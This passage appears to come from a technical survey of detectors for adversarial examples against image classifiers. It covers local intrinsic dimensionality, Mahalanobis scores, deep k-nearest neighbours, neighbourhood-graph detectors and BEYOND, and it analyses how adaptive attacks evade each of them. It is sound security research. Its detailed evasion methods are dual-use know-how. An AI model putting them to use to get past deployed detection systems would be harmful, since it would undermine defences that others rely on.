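Suppose the four nearest neighbours are at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4. The logarithms of rᵢ/r_k are −1.39, −0.69, −0.29 and 0, which average −0.59, so the LID is about 1.7. If the distances are 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4, the logarithms average only −0.08 and the LID is about 12.5.

The farthest neighbour is equally far away in both cases, but in the second case all four neighbours lie in a thin shell, with empty space between it and the input. This is typical of high dimensions, where most of a ball's volume lies near its surface. A ball of radius 3.4 has 13% of the volume of a ball of radius 4 in 12.5 dimensions, but 76% in 1.7 dimensions. The estimate depends only on the ratios of the distances, so multiplying every distance by ten would not change it.

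Ma and colleagues expected adversarial examples to have a high LID for a similar reason. An ordinary image lies on a surface with fairly few dimensions, so some of its neighbours should be close. An attack can change every pixel, so it can push the image off the surface in directions in which ordinary images hardly vary. The altered image's neighbours may then come from several parts of the surface and together span many more dimensions.

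Their detector computes the LID at every layer, 26 in the case of their CIFAR-10 network. It takes the neighbours from a random batch of 100 ordinary training images, which makes the search fast but each estimate noisy. Ma and colleagues then trained a logistic regression, a simple model that computes a final score from a weighted sum of the layers' estimates, on ordinary, noisy and attacked images. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, the detector had an AUC of 98.9% on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.8% for density and network uncertainty combined. It also transferred fairly well, with an AUC of 93.3% against Carlini-Wagner after training only on one-step attacks.

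They also tried to evade their detector by adding a penalty for high LID to the Carlini-Wagner loss. When the detector used all layers, the attack failed on every image. When the detector used only one layer, the attack still failed on 95.7% of CIFAR-10 images.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, took this failure as a sign that the attack was flawed. The Carlini-Wagner attack has no limit on distortion, so it could in principle turn an image of a cat into a real photograph of a dog, and any failure means that the search got stuck. They attributed this to the gradient being calculated as if the current nearest neighbours stayed the same, when other training images become the nearest as the input moves. Following the gradient therefore doesn't lead to a good set of neighbours.

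Their own attack ignored the LID. They raised κ, the setting that makes the Carlini-Wagner attack search for a more confident mistake, and limited the change to any pixel value to at most 0.015, about half the usual CIFAR-10 budget. The classifier's accuracy fell to 2%, and the detector classified 97% of the attacked images as ordinary, compared with 98% of untouched test images. (A summary table in the same paper lists 5% accuracy at a budget of 0.031.) A likely explanation is that a barely successful attack leaves the activations in the sparse area between classes, while a confident one moves them well into the region of the new class.

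Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) also found, in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, that LID was ineffective at detecting adversarial examples made on a different network. An attacker might therefore evade the detector without access to the classifier or any knowledge that a detector exists. Ma and colleagues, however, had proposed LID mainly as a way to study adversarial examples, and they told Athalye and colleagues that they did not intend it as a defence.

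### Mahalanobis distance

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the stored neighbours with a summary of each class. Their detector needs the average activations μ_c of the training images in each class c, and one covariance matrix Σ, which describes how activations vary around their class averages. The score is

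M(x) = max over c of −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

where f(x) is the list of activations for x. The expression after the minus sign is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance relative to the usual spread in each direction. M(x) is close to zero for a typical input and very negative for an unusual one.

Suppose that h₁ and h₂ vary independently, with standard deviations of 2 for h₁ and 0.5 for h₂. The attacked cat at (1.2, 1.6) then has a squared Mahalanobis distance of (0.2/2)² + (2.4/0.5)² = 23 from the average dog at (1, 4). An input at (3.4, 4) is also about 2.4 units from the average dog in ordinary distance, but its squared Mahalanobis distance is only (2.4/2)² = 1.4, because dogs vary more in h₁ than in h₂.

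However, M(x) uses the closest class, whatever label the network gave, so it is low only for inputs that are far from every class. If the cats centre on (2, 1), the attacked photograph is at a squared distance of only 1.6 from them. Its score would look normal, and the detector would miss the mismatch between the photograph's label and its position.

Lee and colleagues had some grounds for modelling each class as a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud, with the same covariance for every class. Under these assumptions, the class probabilities have the same mathematical form as those of a softmax classifier. This doesn't prove that a trained network's activations form such clouds, but assigning images to the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance was about as accurate as using the softmax layer. There are often too few examples to estimate a separate covariance matrix for each class, which *Adversarial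 vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) gives as a practical reason for sharing one.

The full detector adds up scores from several layers as Σ α_ℓ M_ℓ(x), where M_ℓ is the score at layer ℓ and α_ℓ is its weight. Logistic regression sets the weights from examples of ordinary and attacked images, and a layer that doesn't help gets a weight near zero. Early layers can be more informative than the last one, as was often the case for DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest change that alters the label.

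On a 34-layer CIFAR-10 network, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUC of 95.8% against the Carlini-Wagner attack, compared with 82.2% for LID. Ma and colleagues had reported 98.9% for LID against the same kind of attack on a smaller, less accurate network, so changing the network went with a drop of almost 17 points even though no one was trying to evade the detector. The Mahalanobis detector was also sensitive to the attacks used to train it. When Lee and colleagues set its weights using only one-step attacks, its AUC against DeepFool fell from 91.6% to 78.1%.

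None of the four attacks in these tests tried to raise M(x), although the detector itself shows how to do it. Before scoring an image, it moves every pixel by a small amount in the direction that increases M:

x̂ = x + η · sign(∇ₓ M(x))

where η is the size of the step. Lee and colleagues found that this made ordinary and unusual inputs easier to separate. But an attacker can follow the same gradient, adding a penalty for low M(x) to the loss and continuing until the image has both the wrong label and a normal score.

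The detector was also very good at recognising unfamiliar kinds of images, distinguishing house numbers from CIFAR-10 images with an AUC of 99.1%. This is easier than detecting adversarial examples in one way, because nobody had optimised the house numbers to resemble CIFAR-10 images.

### Deep k-nearest neighbours

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, follow an input through the network and check its company at each layer. An altered photograph of a cat starts out close to the original cat, so if the network ends up calling it a dog, some layer must have moved it. Their method, DkNN, finds the k training images with the most similar activations at every layer and looks at their labels. For each possible label j, the nonconformity score counts the neighbours that disagree:

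α(x, j) = the number of neighbours, over all layers, whose label is not j

The method compares this count with the counts for a calibration set of labelled images held out of training. The support for label j, written pⱼ(x), is the share of calibration images whose count is at least as high as α(x, j). DkNN predicts the label with the most support and reports that support as the prediction's credibility.

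Suppose the attacked cat has five neighbours at each of three layers: five cats at the first, three cats and two dogs at the second, and five dogs at the third. Then 8 neighbours disagree with "dog" and only 7 disagree with "cat", so DkNN predicts "cat". If only 4% of calibration images have 7 or more disagreeing neighbours, the prediction has a credibility of 4%. The label is correct, but the low credibility is still a reason to reject the input.

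For MNIST, Papernot and McDaniel ran Deep k-Nearest Neighbors (DkNN) with 75 neighbours per layer and 750 calibration images. The method barely affected accuracy on clean images. Under a Carlini-Wagner attack on the underlying network, the network alone labelled 0.7% of the attacked MNIST images correctly and DkNN labelled 94.4%. Against a many-step attack similar to PGD, DkNN labelled only 16.8% correctly, though most of its wrong predictions had low credibility.

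Papernot and McDaniel also tested an attacker who knew the defence. The attacker picked a training image of another class and altered the input until its first-layer activations resembled the chosen image's. A later section covers this approach, called feature matching. The attack succeeded on 19.6% of MNIST images at a budget of 0.3, and on 70.0% of SVHN images at a budget of 0.1. They were still encouraged, because the successful images looked ambiguous or had visibly turned into the wrong digit.

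Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, pointed out that the attacker only needs most of the neighbours to belong to the wrong class. This attack does more than necessary by reproducing all the activations of one particular image.

The difficulty is that counting neighbours provides no gradient. A training image is either among the k nearest or not, and a tiny change to the input usually makes no difference to the count. Sitawarin and Wagner therefore replaced the hard cutoff with a smooth curve. Their attack changes x′ to minimise

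Σ over i and ℓ of S(‖f_ℓ(xᵢ) − f_ℓ(x′)‖ − η_ℓ), where S(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−4u))

In the experiments, the xᵢ were 75 training images of the wrong class, and f_ℓ gives the activations at layer ℓ. The cutoff η_ℓ is the average distance from a training image to its k-th nearest neighbour at that layer. If the cutoff is 3, a training image at distance 2.5 adds 0.12 to the sum, one at 3.5 adds 0.88 and one at 10 adds almost exactly 1. The curve is steepest around the cutoff, so the attack concentrates on training images that are nearly close enough to count, and distant ones have little effect on it.

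On MNIST, DkNN classified 98.83% of clean images correctly. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, Papernot and McDaniel's attack reduced its accuracy to 88.91%, and the new attack reduced it to 17.44%. An ℓ2 version reduced accuracy to zero, with a mean distortion of 2.16. Some of the altered digits had also become ambiguous to people, such as a 4 whose top had closed to look like a 9.

Sitawarin and Wagner concluded that credibility could not filter out their attacks without a significant loss of accuracy on clean images. Credibility averaged 66% for clean images and 38% for images from an ℓ2 attack with a fixed budget. But because credibility is calculated by comparison with ordinary images, a threshold of 38% can flag as many as 38% of ordinary inputs.

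Other researchers got around the missing gradient in different ways. *AdvKnn* (2019), for example, uses a differentiable network block to approximate which neighbours an input has.

### Why attackers can reach ordinary regions

All four detectors use activations, which are a differentiable function of the pixels (except at isolated kinks). An attacker can therefore use gradients to control an input's position in latent space as well as its label. An attack optimized only for a wrong label doesn't constrain that position, and the input often ends up somewhere unusual. If the attacker adds a term for position to the objective, the attack can move the input into a region full of ordinary images of the wrong class.

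If each activation responds to the pixels as the output of the first section's linear model did, an attacker who uses every pixel can shift one activation by about 4.8. To move the cat from (2, 1) to the middle of the dogs at (1, 4), h₁ must fall by 1 and h₂ must rise by 3. The attacker can use about 21% of the pixel values to lower h₁ and a separate 62% to raise h₂. If the two sets of weights are unrelated, each group of pixels has almost no net effect on the other activation. The photograph then sits at the dogs' mean, where its density is high, its Mahalanobis distance is zero and its nearest neighbours at that layer are dogs.

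Real networks are not linear and have many more activations to control; the last hidden layer of Lee and colleagues' network has 512. The attacker has to take many small steps and may not reach an exact point, but doesn't need to, because a detector must accept the whole region over which ordinary images vary. Checking several layers adds conditions, but every layer depends on the same pixels, and each layer's output determines the next. An input whose activations closely match those of a dog image at an early layer will therefore tend to resemble that image at later layers too.

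Sitawarin and Wagner's results suggest that the network is the weak part of DkNN. Their ℓ2 attack also reduced the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier that compared raw pixels to 9.9%, but the successful changes averaged 6.57 in size, about three times the 2.16 needed against DkNN. Comparing activations instead of pixels made the classifier more accurate on clean images but much easier to fool. *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019) nevertheless suggests that neighbours in a network's representation could provide both accuracy and robustness. For that to work, small changes to the pixels must not move the representation far.

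### Deep Latent Defence

Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Latent Defence*, tried to make latent space harder to manipulate. They started with an adversarially trained network and attached encoders, small networks that compress a layer's activations into a shorter list of numbers (10 for MNIST and 100 for SVHN). They also trained the encoders on attacked images, partly with a contrastive loss that pulls images of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. If two images lie a distance D apart, the loss is

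½D² if they have the same label, and ½ · max(0, 1 − D)² if they have different labels

At a distance of 0.4, the loss is 0.08 for a pair of images from the same class and 0.18 for a pair from different classes. The loss stops pushing images of different classes apart once the distance between them is at least 1.

For each encoder, the detector finds an input's ten nearest training images and counts how many have a label other than the one the network predicted. It adds up the counts and flags the input if the total exceeds a threshold. Zizzo and colleagues set this threshold using 750 held-out images. They also removed training images that the network mislabels, which reduced false positives.

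Their adaptive attack combined the network's predictions with those made through the encoders. After finding an image that fooled the classifier, it moved the image's encoded position towards the average position of the wrong class. They varied the strength of this pull and reported the setting that worked best for the attacker.

| Images (ℓ∞ budget) | Attack | Correct without detector | Correct or flagged with detector | AUC |
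| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST (0.3) | PGD on the classifier | 91.2% | 97.6% | 99% |
| MNIST (0.3) | Adaptive | 92.7% | 95.6% | 98.2% |
| SVHN (0.05) | PGD on the classifier | 22.6% | 79.7% | 90.6% |
| SVHN (0.05) | Adaptive | 28.9% | 51.3% | 81.1% |

On SVHN, the detector added 57 percentage points against an attacker who ignored it and 22 against one who took it into account. These gains are meaningful, but the detector had a false-positive rate of 10%, and the figures in the table don't count wrongly flagged ordinary images as failures. On MNIST, most of the improvement came from adversarial training.

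The 22 points may also be too generous. Moving an image towards the average position of a class is a stricter goal than an attack needs, much as Papernot and McDaniel's feature matching was. Zizzo and colleagues did not try the smoothed neighbour count that had broken DkNN earlier that year, which would be well suited to attacking this detector.

They got their best results by placing encoders on the first two or three layers, because an adversarial example looks more like its new class in deeper layers. But Ma and colleagues had found that for LID on CIFAR-10, the early layers were of little use and the softmax layer worked best. The most useful layer seems to vary with the network, the detector and the attack, so a defender can't rely on one chosen in advance.

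### Do stronger feature extractors help?

Detectors designed in 2025 and 2026 can use features from much larger networks than the ones in these experiments. Better features can group ordinary images more tightly by meaning, which should make unusual inputs easier to detect. But these networks are still differentiable functions of the pixels, so attackers can use the same method. Many are also public, so an attacker can practise on an exact copy.

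The older results give little reason to expect that a more accurate classifier will by itself help these detectors. Kernel density and LID both did worse on a more accurate CIFAR-10 network than on the one their designers had used, although the tests differed in other ways too. In 2026, attacks by Vashagh and Razavi-Far made four older kinds of detector rate adversarial images as more normal than ordinary ones. Their classifier was less accurate than the best available, so this result doesn't show whether higher accuracy would help.

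How far a small change to the pixels can move the features matters more. Adversarial training reduces that movement, which is partly why Deep Latent Defence kept some of its benefit under an adaptive attack. A large extractor with ordinary training lacks this protection, however well it separates clean images. Replacing the distance or density score with a graph of the input's neighbours, as the detectors in the next section do, doesn't provide it either.

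## Latent neighbourhood graphs

Deep k-nearest neighbours counts the labels of the training images around an input, and local intrinsic dimensionality reduces their distances from it to a single number. Neither method uses the neighbours' positions relative to one another. Abusnaina, Wu and colleagues tried to use this information in *Adversarial Example Detection Using Latent Neighborhood Graph* (2021). Their detector turns an input and its neighbours into a graph, which is a set of points (nodes) with links between some of them (edges). A second neural network uses the graph to classify the input as ordinary or adversarial.

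Earlier defences had also used neighbours from the training data. PeerNets, a type of classifier, looks up neighbours for every pixel of its internal feature maps, and another detector identifies the training images that most influenced a prediction. Abusnaina and colleagues considered both too slow and used only the activations of the last hidden layer, which they call the input's embedding.

### Building the graph

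The detector needs a reference set. For CIFAR-10, Abusnaina and colleagues kept 5,000 labelled images out of the classifier's training and discarded any that the classifier got wrong. They then attacked each remaining image and added the adversarial version to the set. They hope that a new adversarial input will lie near old ones.

When an input arrives, the detector finds the k reference points with the closest embeddings, and then the k points closest to each of those. With k = 5, this two-hop breadth-first search finds at most 5 + 25 = 30 neighbours, and fewer if the lists overlap. The choice of k came from a test on the one-step fast gradient sign attack, using a simpler version of the graph. The AUC rose from 96.39% at k = 2 to 99.54% at k = 5, then fell to 99.17% at k = 6.

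Two short hops and one long hop can reach different points. If the data lie on a sheet rolled up like a Swiss roll, a point on the next layer may be close in a straight line but far away along the sheet. Short hops are more likely than a long one to follow the sheet instead of jumping to the next layer.

The next step is to decide which nodes to link. For nodes i and j whose embeddings are a distance d(i, j) apart, the detector computes

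A(i, j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t·d(i, j) + θ))

The detector learns the two constants t and θ during training. If t = −2 and θ = −4, the exponent is 2d − 4. For two nodes at distance 1, exp(−2) = 0.14 and the weight is 0.88. At distance 3, exp(2) = 7.4 and the weight is 0.12. The detector draws an edge wherever the weight reaches a threshold, which Abusnaina and colleagues chose by trying several values on validation data. With a threshold of 0.5, this example links all pairs at a distance of 2 or less.

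With t = 2 and θ = 4, the two weights swap, and the detector would link distant nodes but not close ones. The formula permits a positive t, but Abusnaina and colleagues describe the edges as joining nodes closer than some cutoff, so t must be negative. The detector links the input itself to every neighbour, regardless of distance.

The result is two tables, one with the nodes' embeddings and one with the edges. Neither table records which nodes are adversarial, so the second network has to infer this from the embeddings.

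That second network is a graph attention network. Each layer updates every node by mixing in information from the nodes linked to it, and the network learns how much weight to give each link. If three linked nodes get attention scores of 2, 1 and 0, softmax turns these into weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. After four such layers, an ordinary layer of 512 units feeds two outputs, "benign" and "adversarial". Abusnaina and colleagues trained the network and the edge constants together, on graphs from ordinary images and from images altered by a single kind of attack.

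### Results against attackers unaware of the detector

In the main CIFAR-10 test, the classifier labelled 93.41% of clean images correctly, and the attackers did not know about the detector. The table gives AUCs for several detectors, including the two older methods from the previous section and a 2019 detector by Hu and colleagues, which adds random noise to an input and counts the steps needed to change its label.

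| Detector | Fast gradient sign | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neighbourhood graph, trained on the attack tested | 99.88% | 91.39% | 89.74% | 84.03% |
| Neighbourhood graph, trained on Carlini-Wagner only | 98.51% | 63.14% | 89.74% | 58.47% |
| Hu and colleagues | 84.44% | 58.55% | 90.99% | 53.54% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality, trained on the attack tested | 73.56% | 67.95% | 55.60% | 56.25% |
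| Deep k-nearest neighbours | 61.50% | 51.18% | 61.46% | 52.11% |

The budgets differ between columns. The fast gradient sign attack could change each pixel value by up to 0.05 (about 13/255), PGD by up to 0.02 (about 5/255) and AutoAttack by up to 8/255. Abusnaina and colleagues chose small budgets at which the attacks still fooled the classifier more than half the time, because smaller changes are harder to detect.

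The second row is more relevant to a real defender, who can't choose which attack to face. When the detector was trained only on Carlini-Wagner examples, its AUC fell by 28 points on PGD and by almost 26 on AutoAttack, where it did little better than guessing. On PGD, the AUC fell by a similar amount for STL-10, a smaller collection of labelled photographs (from 99.35% to 69.20%), but by much less for ImageNet (from 98.42% to 89.61%).

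Abusnaina and colleagues claim that their graph detector beats other detectors by a significant margin on unseen attacks, which is true in many cases but not all. On CIFAR-10, local intrinsic dimensionality trained on Carlini-Wagner examples reached 61.27% against PGD, less than two points behind the graph detector. On STL-10, the detector by Hu and colleagues reached 86.45% against PGD, compared with 69.20% for the graph detector.

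The scores of the older detectors also need caution. Against Carlini-Wagner on CIFAR-10, local intrinsic dimensionality had AUCs of 98.9% and 82.2% in the two earlier tests, but only 55.6% here. The networks and attack settings differed, so these figures could all be correct. But with such a wide range, a detector's rank in one paper's table is weak evidence of how it would do elsewhere, and the same applies to the neighbourhood graph.

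The method is also slow, taking an average of 1.55 seconds per CIFAR-10 image to find the neighbours, build the graph and classify it. The detector by Hu and colleagues took 14.05 seconds, but even at 1.55 seconds each, a million images would take about 18 days if processed one at a time.

### How much the graph contributes

Abusnaina and colleagues also tested simpler versions of their detector. The simplest links each node to its k nearest neighbours and uses only clean reference images. It had an AUC of 54.29% against PGD on CIFAR-10. Adding adversarial reference images raised this to 85.78%, and learning the edges while still using only clean images raised it to 85.62%. The full detector does both and reached 91.39%, so either change alone brought most of the gain.

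Another comparison kept the adversarial reference images and varied only the edges. With no edges, the detector still had an AUC of 87.21% against PGD, about four points below the full version. Against Carlini-Wagner, linking the input to all its neighbours in addition to the nearest-neighbour links worked better than learning the edges (91.51% compared with 89.74%).

On CIFAR-10, most of the detector's ability seems to come from which reference points it retrieves, and the pattern of edges adds at most a few percentage points of AUC. Edges mattered more on ImageNet against Carlini-Wagner, where the AUC was 77.42% without edges and 86.05% with learned ones. They made no real difference against PGD on ImageNet. The results don't include any measure of variation between training runs, so gaps of a point or two may be noise.

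### The "white-box" test

All these attackers ignored the detector. Abusnaina and colleagues also ran what they call a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows how the detector works and has the full training and reference sets, but not the detector's learned parameters. This attacker is weaker than "white-box" usually implies.

The attack adds one term to the Carlini-Wagner objective. It minimises

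‖x′ − x‖² + c · (ℓ(x′) − Σ ‖z(x′) − z(v)‖), summed over the adversarial nodes v in the graph

Here ℓ is the misclassification loss and z maps an image to its embedding. The new term pushes the input away from adversarial reference points, because the detector should classify a graph with only benign neighbours as benign. The attack rebuilds the graph at every step, since the neighbours change as the input moves.

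Under this attack, the AUC was 84.38% on CIFAR-10, 86.49% on ImageNet and 91.13% on STL-10, compared with 89.74%, 86.05% and 93.95% under the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack. On ImageNet, the detector-aware attack was therefore slightly easier to detect than the ordinary one. An attacker can always ignore knowledge of the detector, so this result points to a weakness in the detector-aware attack.

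The attack's objective is weak because it leaves out the graph network's output, which the attacker needs to change. It uses distance from adversarial neighbours instead, which is a poor substitute in two situations. If the graph contains no adversarial nodes, the distance term is zero and gives the attack no direction, even though the network may still flag the input. If the graph does contain some, the term favours greater distance without limit, which can push the input into a region where no ordinary images lie. Carlini and Wagner warned in 2017 that the most obvious loss function often makes a defence look much more robust than it is.

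Withholding the detector's parameters doesn't protect it much either. An attacker with the training and reference sets could train a copy of the detector and attack that, as Carlini and Wagner's middle level of attacker knowledge allows. Abusnaina and colleagues didn't test this attack.

An attacker who has the parameters could do even better. Neighbour selection and the edge threshold are hard cutoffs, which provide no useful gradient. But the edge weights A(i, j) come from a smooth formula, so the attacker can use them in place of the thresholded edges. The attacker could hold the set of neighbours fixed for a few steps while following the gradient of the graph network's output, then rebuild the graph and repeat. A later section covers stronger attacks on a classifier and detector together.

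A more basic problem is that the reference set is fixed, so the graph depends on the input only through its last-layer embedding. If an attacker moves a cat photograph's embedding onto that of an ordinary dog photograph, as in the previous section, the detector will build the same graph for both and give the same output, however good the graph network is. Even if the embeddings are only close, the detector should retrieve mostly the same neighbours.

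The 84.38% is therefore the detector's score against one particular attack and puts no lower limit on its score against a fully informed attacker.

### BEYOND: comparing an input with its own copies

He, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Be Your Own Neighborhood*, criticised neighbourhood graphs because the detector needs adversarial examples to build its graph, so it depends on the attacks used to make them and generalises poorly to others. The table above supports this. They also state that adaptive attacks can bypass the detector, which is plausible for the reasons just given, but they didn't attack it. Its code was not public, so they copied its scores from the original paper.

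Their own detector, BEYOND, makes 50 altered copies of each input by flipping, cropping, changing the colours and converting to grey. It treats these copies as the input's neighbours instead of using a reference set. An attacker may easily move one image to the wrong region of latent space but should find it harder to move all its copies there too.

To compare the copies, BEYOND uses a second network trained by self-supervised learning, which means learning from images without labels. The method, SimSiam, trains the network to give similar representations to different altered copies of the same picture. He and colleagues left this network unchanged and added a layer that predicts labels. BEYOND then makes two checks:

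- Label consistency is the number of copies to which the second network gives the same label that the main classifier gave the original input.
- Representation similarity is the number of copies whose representation points in nearly the same direction as the original's, measured by the cosine of the angle between them.

BEYOND flags an input if either number is too low. (The published algorithm counts the copies that are *not* similar enough, which must be a slip, because that would flag the most consistent inputs.) Suppose the classifier labels an attacked cat photograph "dog", but the second network labels only 19 of the 50 copies "dog". If ordinary images rarely get fewer than 35 matching labels, BEYOND rejects the photograph. He et al. set the thresholds to flag 5% of ordinary images, which required no adversarial examples.

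Their mathematical argument assumes that the features change in proportion to the pixels. An attack moves the input's features by a vector u and those of a flipped or cropped copy by a different vector m, because flipping or cropping the image also alters the attack. The gap between their features is then at least the difference between the lengths of u and m. If u has length 5 and m has length 2, the gap is at least 3, whereas for an ordinary image it is close to zero.

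BEYOND assumes that the attack moves the second network's features a long way and that altering the image weakens the effect. Both assumptions are reasonable if the attacker is only trying to fool the main classifier. An attacker who knows about the detector can look for a change that moves the input and its copies together, which keeps the gap small.

BEYOND did very well against attackers who did not know about it. On CIFAR-10, its AUC was 99.28% for PGD and 99.16% for AutoAttack, compared with 63.14% and 58.47% for the neighbourhood graph trained on Carlini-Wagner. On ImageNet, the graph trained on PGD had a slightly higher AUC for that attack than BEYOND (98.42% compared with 96.26%). BEYOND's detection rates at a fixed threshold are less impressive than its AUCs. With a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, it caught 82.8% of PGD attacks at a false-positive rate of 5%, and 69.5% at 3%.

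### BEYOND under adaptive attack

He and colleagues expected BEYOND to resist informed attackers because evading its two checks requires conflicting changes to the image. An attack has to change the image a lot to make the second network mislabel the copies, but only a small change keeps the copies' representations close to the original's. When an attack optimizes for both, the two gradients partly cancel out.

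The goals don't conflict in principle, though. An ordinary dog photograph passes both checks with the label "dog", so images that satisfy both exist, but the attacker may not be able to reach one within the budget. He et al. found that the conflict fades as the budget grows, and that their attack broke the detector completely above 16/255.

That attack minimises the sum of three terms: the classifier's loss for the target label, the second network's average loss for that label over the copies, and −α times the average similarity between the copies and the input. BEYOND always makes its copies in the same way, so the attacker can reproduce them exactly. The AUC on CIFAR-10 fell to 63.91% at α = 1, compared with 82.03% at α = 0 and 64.57% at α = 10. No values between 0 and 1 or between 1 and 10 were tested, so the attack may be somewhat stronger at another α.

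Surprisingly, BEYOND was harder to attack when it used fewer copies. He and colleagues suggest that many of the 50 copies are similar, which gives the attacker more information about each type of alteration, and that it is harder to pass the detector's checks on a few very different copies at once.

BEYOND was also tested against Orthogonal-PGD, an attack built for detectors, which a later section explains. Scores are the share of images on which the attack failed to get a wrong label past the detector, at a false-positive rate of 5%. With a perturbation budget of 0.01 (about 2.6/255), BEYOND scored 88.38% against one version of the attack and 79.63% against the other. At 8/255, its scores fell to 13.80% and 8.04%. Other detectors did worse, mostly scoring zero at the larger budget, but BEYOND is still not a working defence there, because the stronger version of the attack beat it on about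 92% of images.

Combining BEYOND with an adversarially trained classifier apparently raised the figures at 8/255 to 94.5% and 91.5%. These are hard to accept at face value because of another test in the same paper. He and colleagues ran AutoAttack, which takes no account of the detector, on four such combinations and found robust accuracies between 81.3% and 84.4%. Counting only the images that the classifiers originally labelled correctly raises this to at most about 92%. The adaptive attacks were therefore no better than AutoAttack, and one of them seems to have been worse. An attacker who knows the detector could also have run AutoAttack, so the adaptive attacks probably missed a good deal of weakness in the defence.

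No independent group seems to have attacked BEYOND again since then. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) compares its own detector, RLT, with BEYOND, but uses BEYOND's published figures. RLT checks whether small networks trained on ordinary images can reconstruct the activations of earlier layers from those of the last layer. It also measures how much the output changes when the image changes slightly.

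The comparison is still useful for judging the attack, because Orthogonal-PGD was not the strongest attack on RLT and may not be the strongest on BEYOND either. At 8/255 and a false-positive rate of 5%, RLT withstood Orthogonal-PGD on 33.70% of images, compared with 13.80% for BEYOND. But when Yun and colleagues used PGD to lower RLT's combined score directly, its result fell to between 20.72% and 23.39%, depending on how much weight the attack gave to evading the detector.

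Yun et al. calculate that BEYOND adds almost 12 times as many parameters as the CIFAR-10 classifier has, compared with about 5 times for the neighbourhood graph and 1.5 times for RLT. He et al. timed BEYOND at 1.12 seconds and the neighbourhood graph at 9.22 seconds. Abusnaina et al., who developed the graph detector, had reported that it took one-sixth as long.

### Graphs of the network's own computation

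Two detectors from 2026 instead build graphs whose nodes are parts of the classifier's computation on a single input, so they don't need to search for neighbours among other images.

*NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues, 2026) builds a graph of the parts of a network that become active as it processes an input. Each node is a neuron or a channel (a group of units that respond to the same pattern at different places in the image) and stores a few summary statistics, such as the average activation. The method drops nodes with very low activity. Edges follow the network's connections and carry their learned weights. A graph neural network then uses the graph to classify the input as ordinary or adversarial. For a small CIFAR-10 classifier, the average graph had 2,330 nodes and about 109,000 edges.

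On CIFAR-10, the detector's AUCs ranged from 99.45% to 99.98% when it was trained and tested on the same attack. They were all above 99.7% when it was trained on attacks that use the classifier's gradients and tested on attacks that don't, or vice versa.

But the budget was as large as 0.3, nearly ten times the usual 8/255, and such large changes should leave much stronger traces in the activations. The tests between types of attack also seem to have been very small. The reported rates are all multiples of one in 30, which suggests about 30 attacked and 30 ordinary images per test. A sample of that size is too small to measure a false-positive rate of 1%, but the paper reports detection rates at that level.

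Ben Hmida and colleagues state clearly that they did not test NeuroTrace against any attack designed to evade it. They recommend it for investigating incidents afterwards, when speed matters less. Its speed is unclear because the paper gives the time to extract a CIFAR-10 graph as 15–25 milliseconds in one place and 16–21 seconds in another.

*GraphRectify* uses a much smaller graph. It takes the activations at four stages of the classifier and compresses each into a node of 128 numbers. Each edge's strength depends on the cosine similarity between its two nodes, with negative values set to zero. Every node also has an edge to itself, with a strength of 2 before scaling. If a node's similarities to the other three are 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2, the total is 2.9, so the edge to itself gets 69% of the weight and the other three get 21%, 10% and 0%.

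*GraphRectify* aims to reuse a detector when the classifier changes. A new classifier arranges its activations differently, so the old detector performed poorly without adaptation, with an average AUC of only 30%. *GraphRectify* freezes the part of the detector that processes the graph and trains new layers to translate the new classifier's activations. A small correction network compares each new node with the matching node from the old classifier and adjusts each of the new node's numbers by at most 0.1. The old classifier must run alongside the new one, which adds computation for every input.

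Unlike NeuroTrace, this detector was tested against attacks that targeted it. Each attack had a budget of 8/255 and tried to raise the classifier's loss while lowering the detector's adversarial score. The detector's AUC averaged 87.7% over three datasets, three changes of classifier and four attacks, compared with 84.0% for a detector trained from scratch on the new classifier. The attacks reduced the classifier's accuracy to 9%.

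At a fixed threshold, the detector classified 70.8% of inputs correctly as ordinary or adversarial. If half of those inputs were adversarial, its false-positive and miss rates add up to 58%. The classifiers also mislabelled 15% of clean images. By Tramèr's sum, these results support a robust accuracy with detection of at least 27%, but only against these attacks.

Stronger attacks may well exist. The detector's AUC was lowest against the one-step attack, at 83.6%, and highest against the most elaborate attack, which took 100 steps, at 91.2%. More steps should help an attacker, so the longer attacks were probably optimising the wrong objective. All four attacks gave equal weight to fooling the classifier and evading the detector. The classifier's loss can keep growing long after the label is wrong, but the reward for evading the detector stops growing once the detector is confident that the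 input is clean. A long attack can therefore use most of its steps to make the classifier more confident in its mistake.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far, from the same research group, attacked older detectors directly. One of these, which applies logistic regression to the classifier's activations, missed 98% of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 and all of them on STL-10 at its normal threshold. They did not include *GraphRectify* in that test, so it is still unknown how much of its 87.7% comes from the graph and how much from the choice of attack.

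## The first adaptive attacks on detectors

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner attacked ten detectors from the first seven papers on detecting adversarial examples, and beat all ten. They had to rebuild seven of them from the published descriptions because the designers had not released their code.

They began with an attacker who doesn't know that the detector exists. If this attack succeeds, there is little reason to test a better-informed attacker. If it fails, the next attacker gets full access to the detector. An attacker who knows the design but not the trained parameters matters only if the attack with full access succeeds, because keeping the parameters secret might then still protect the system.

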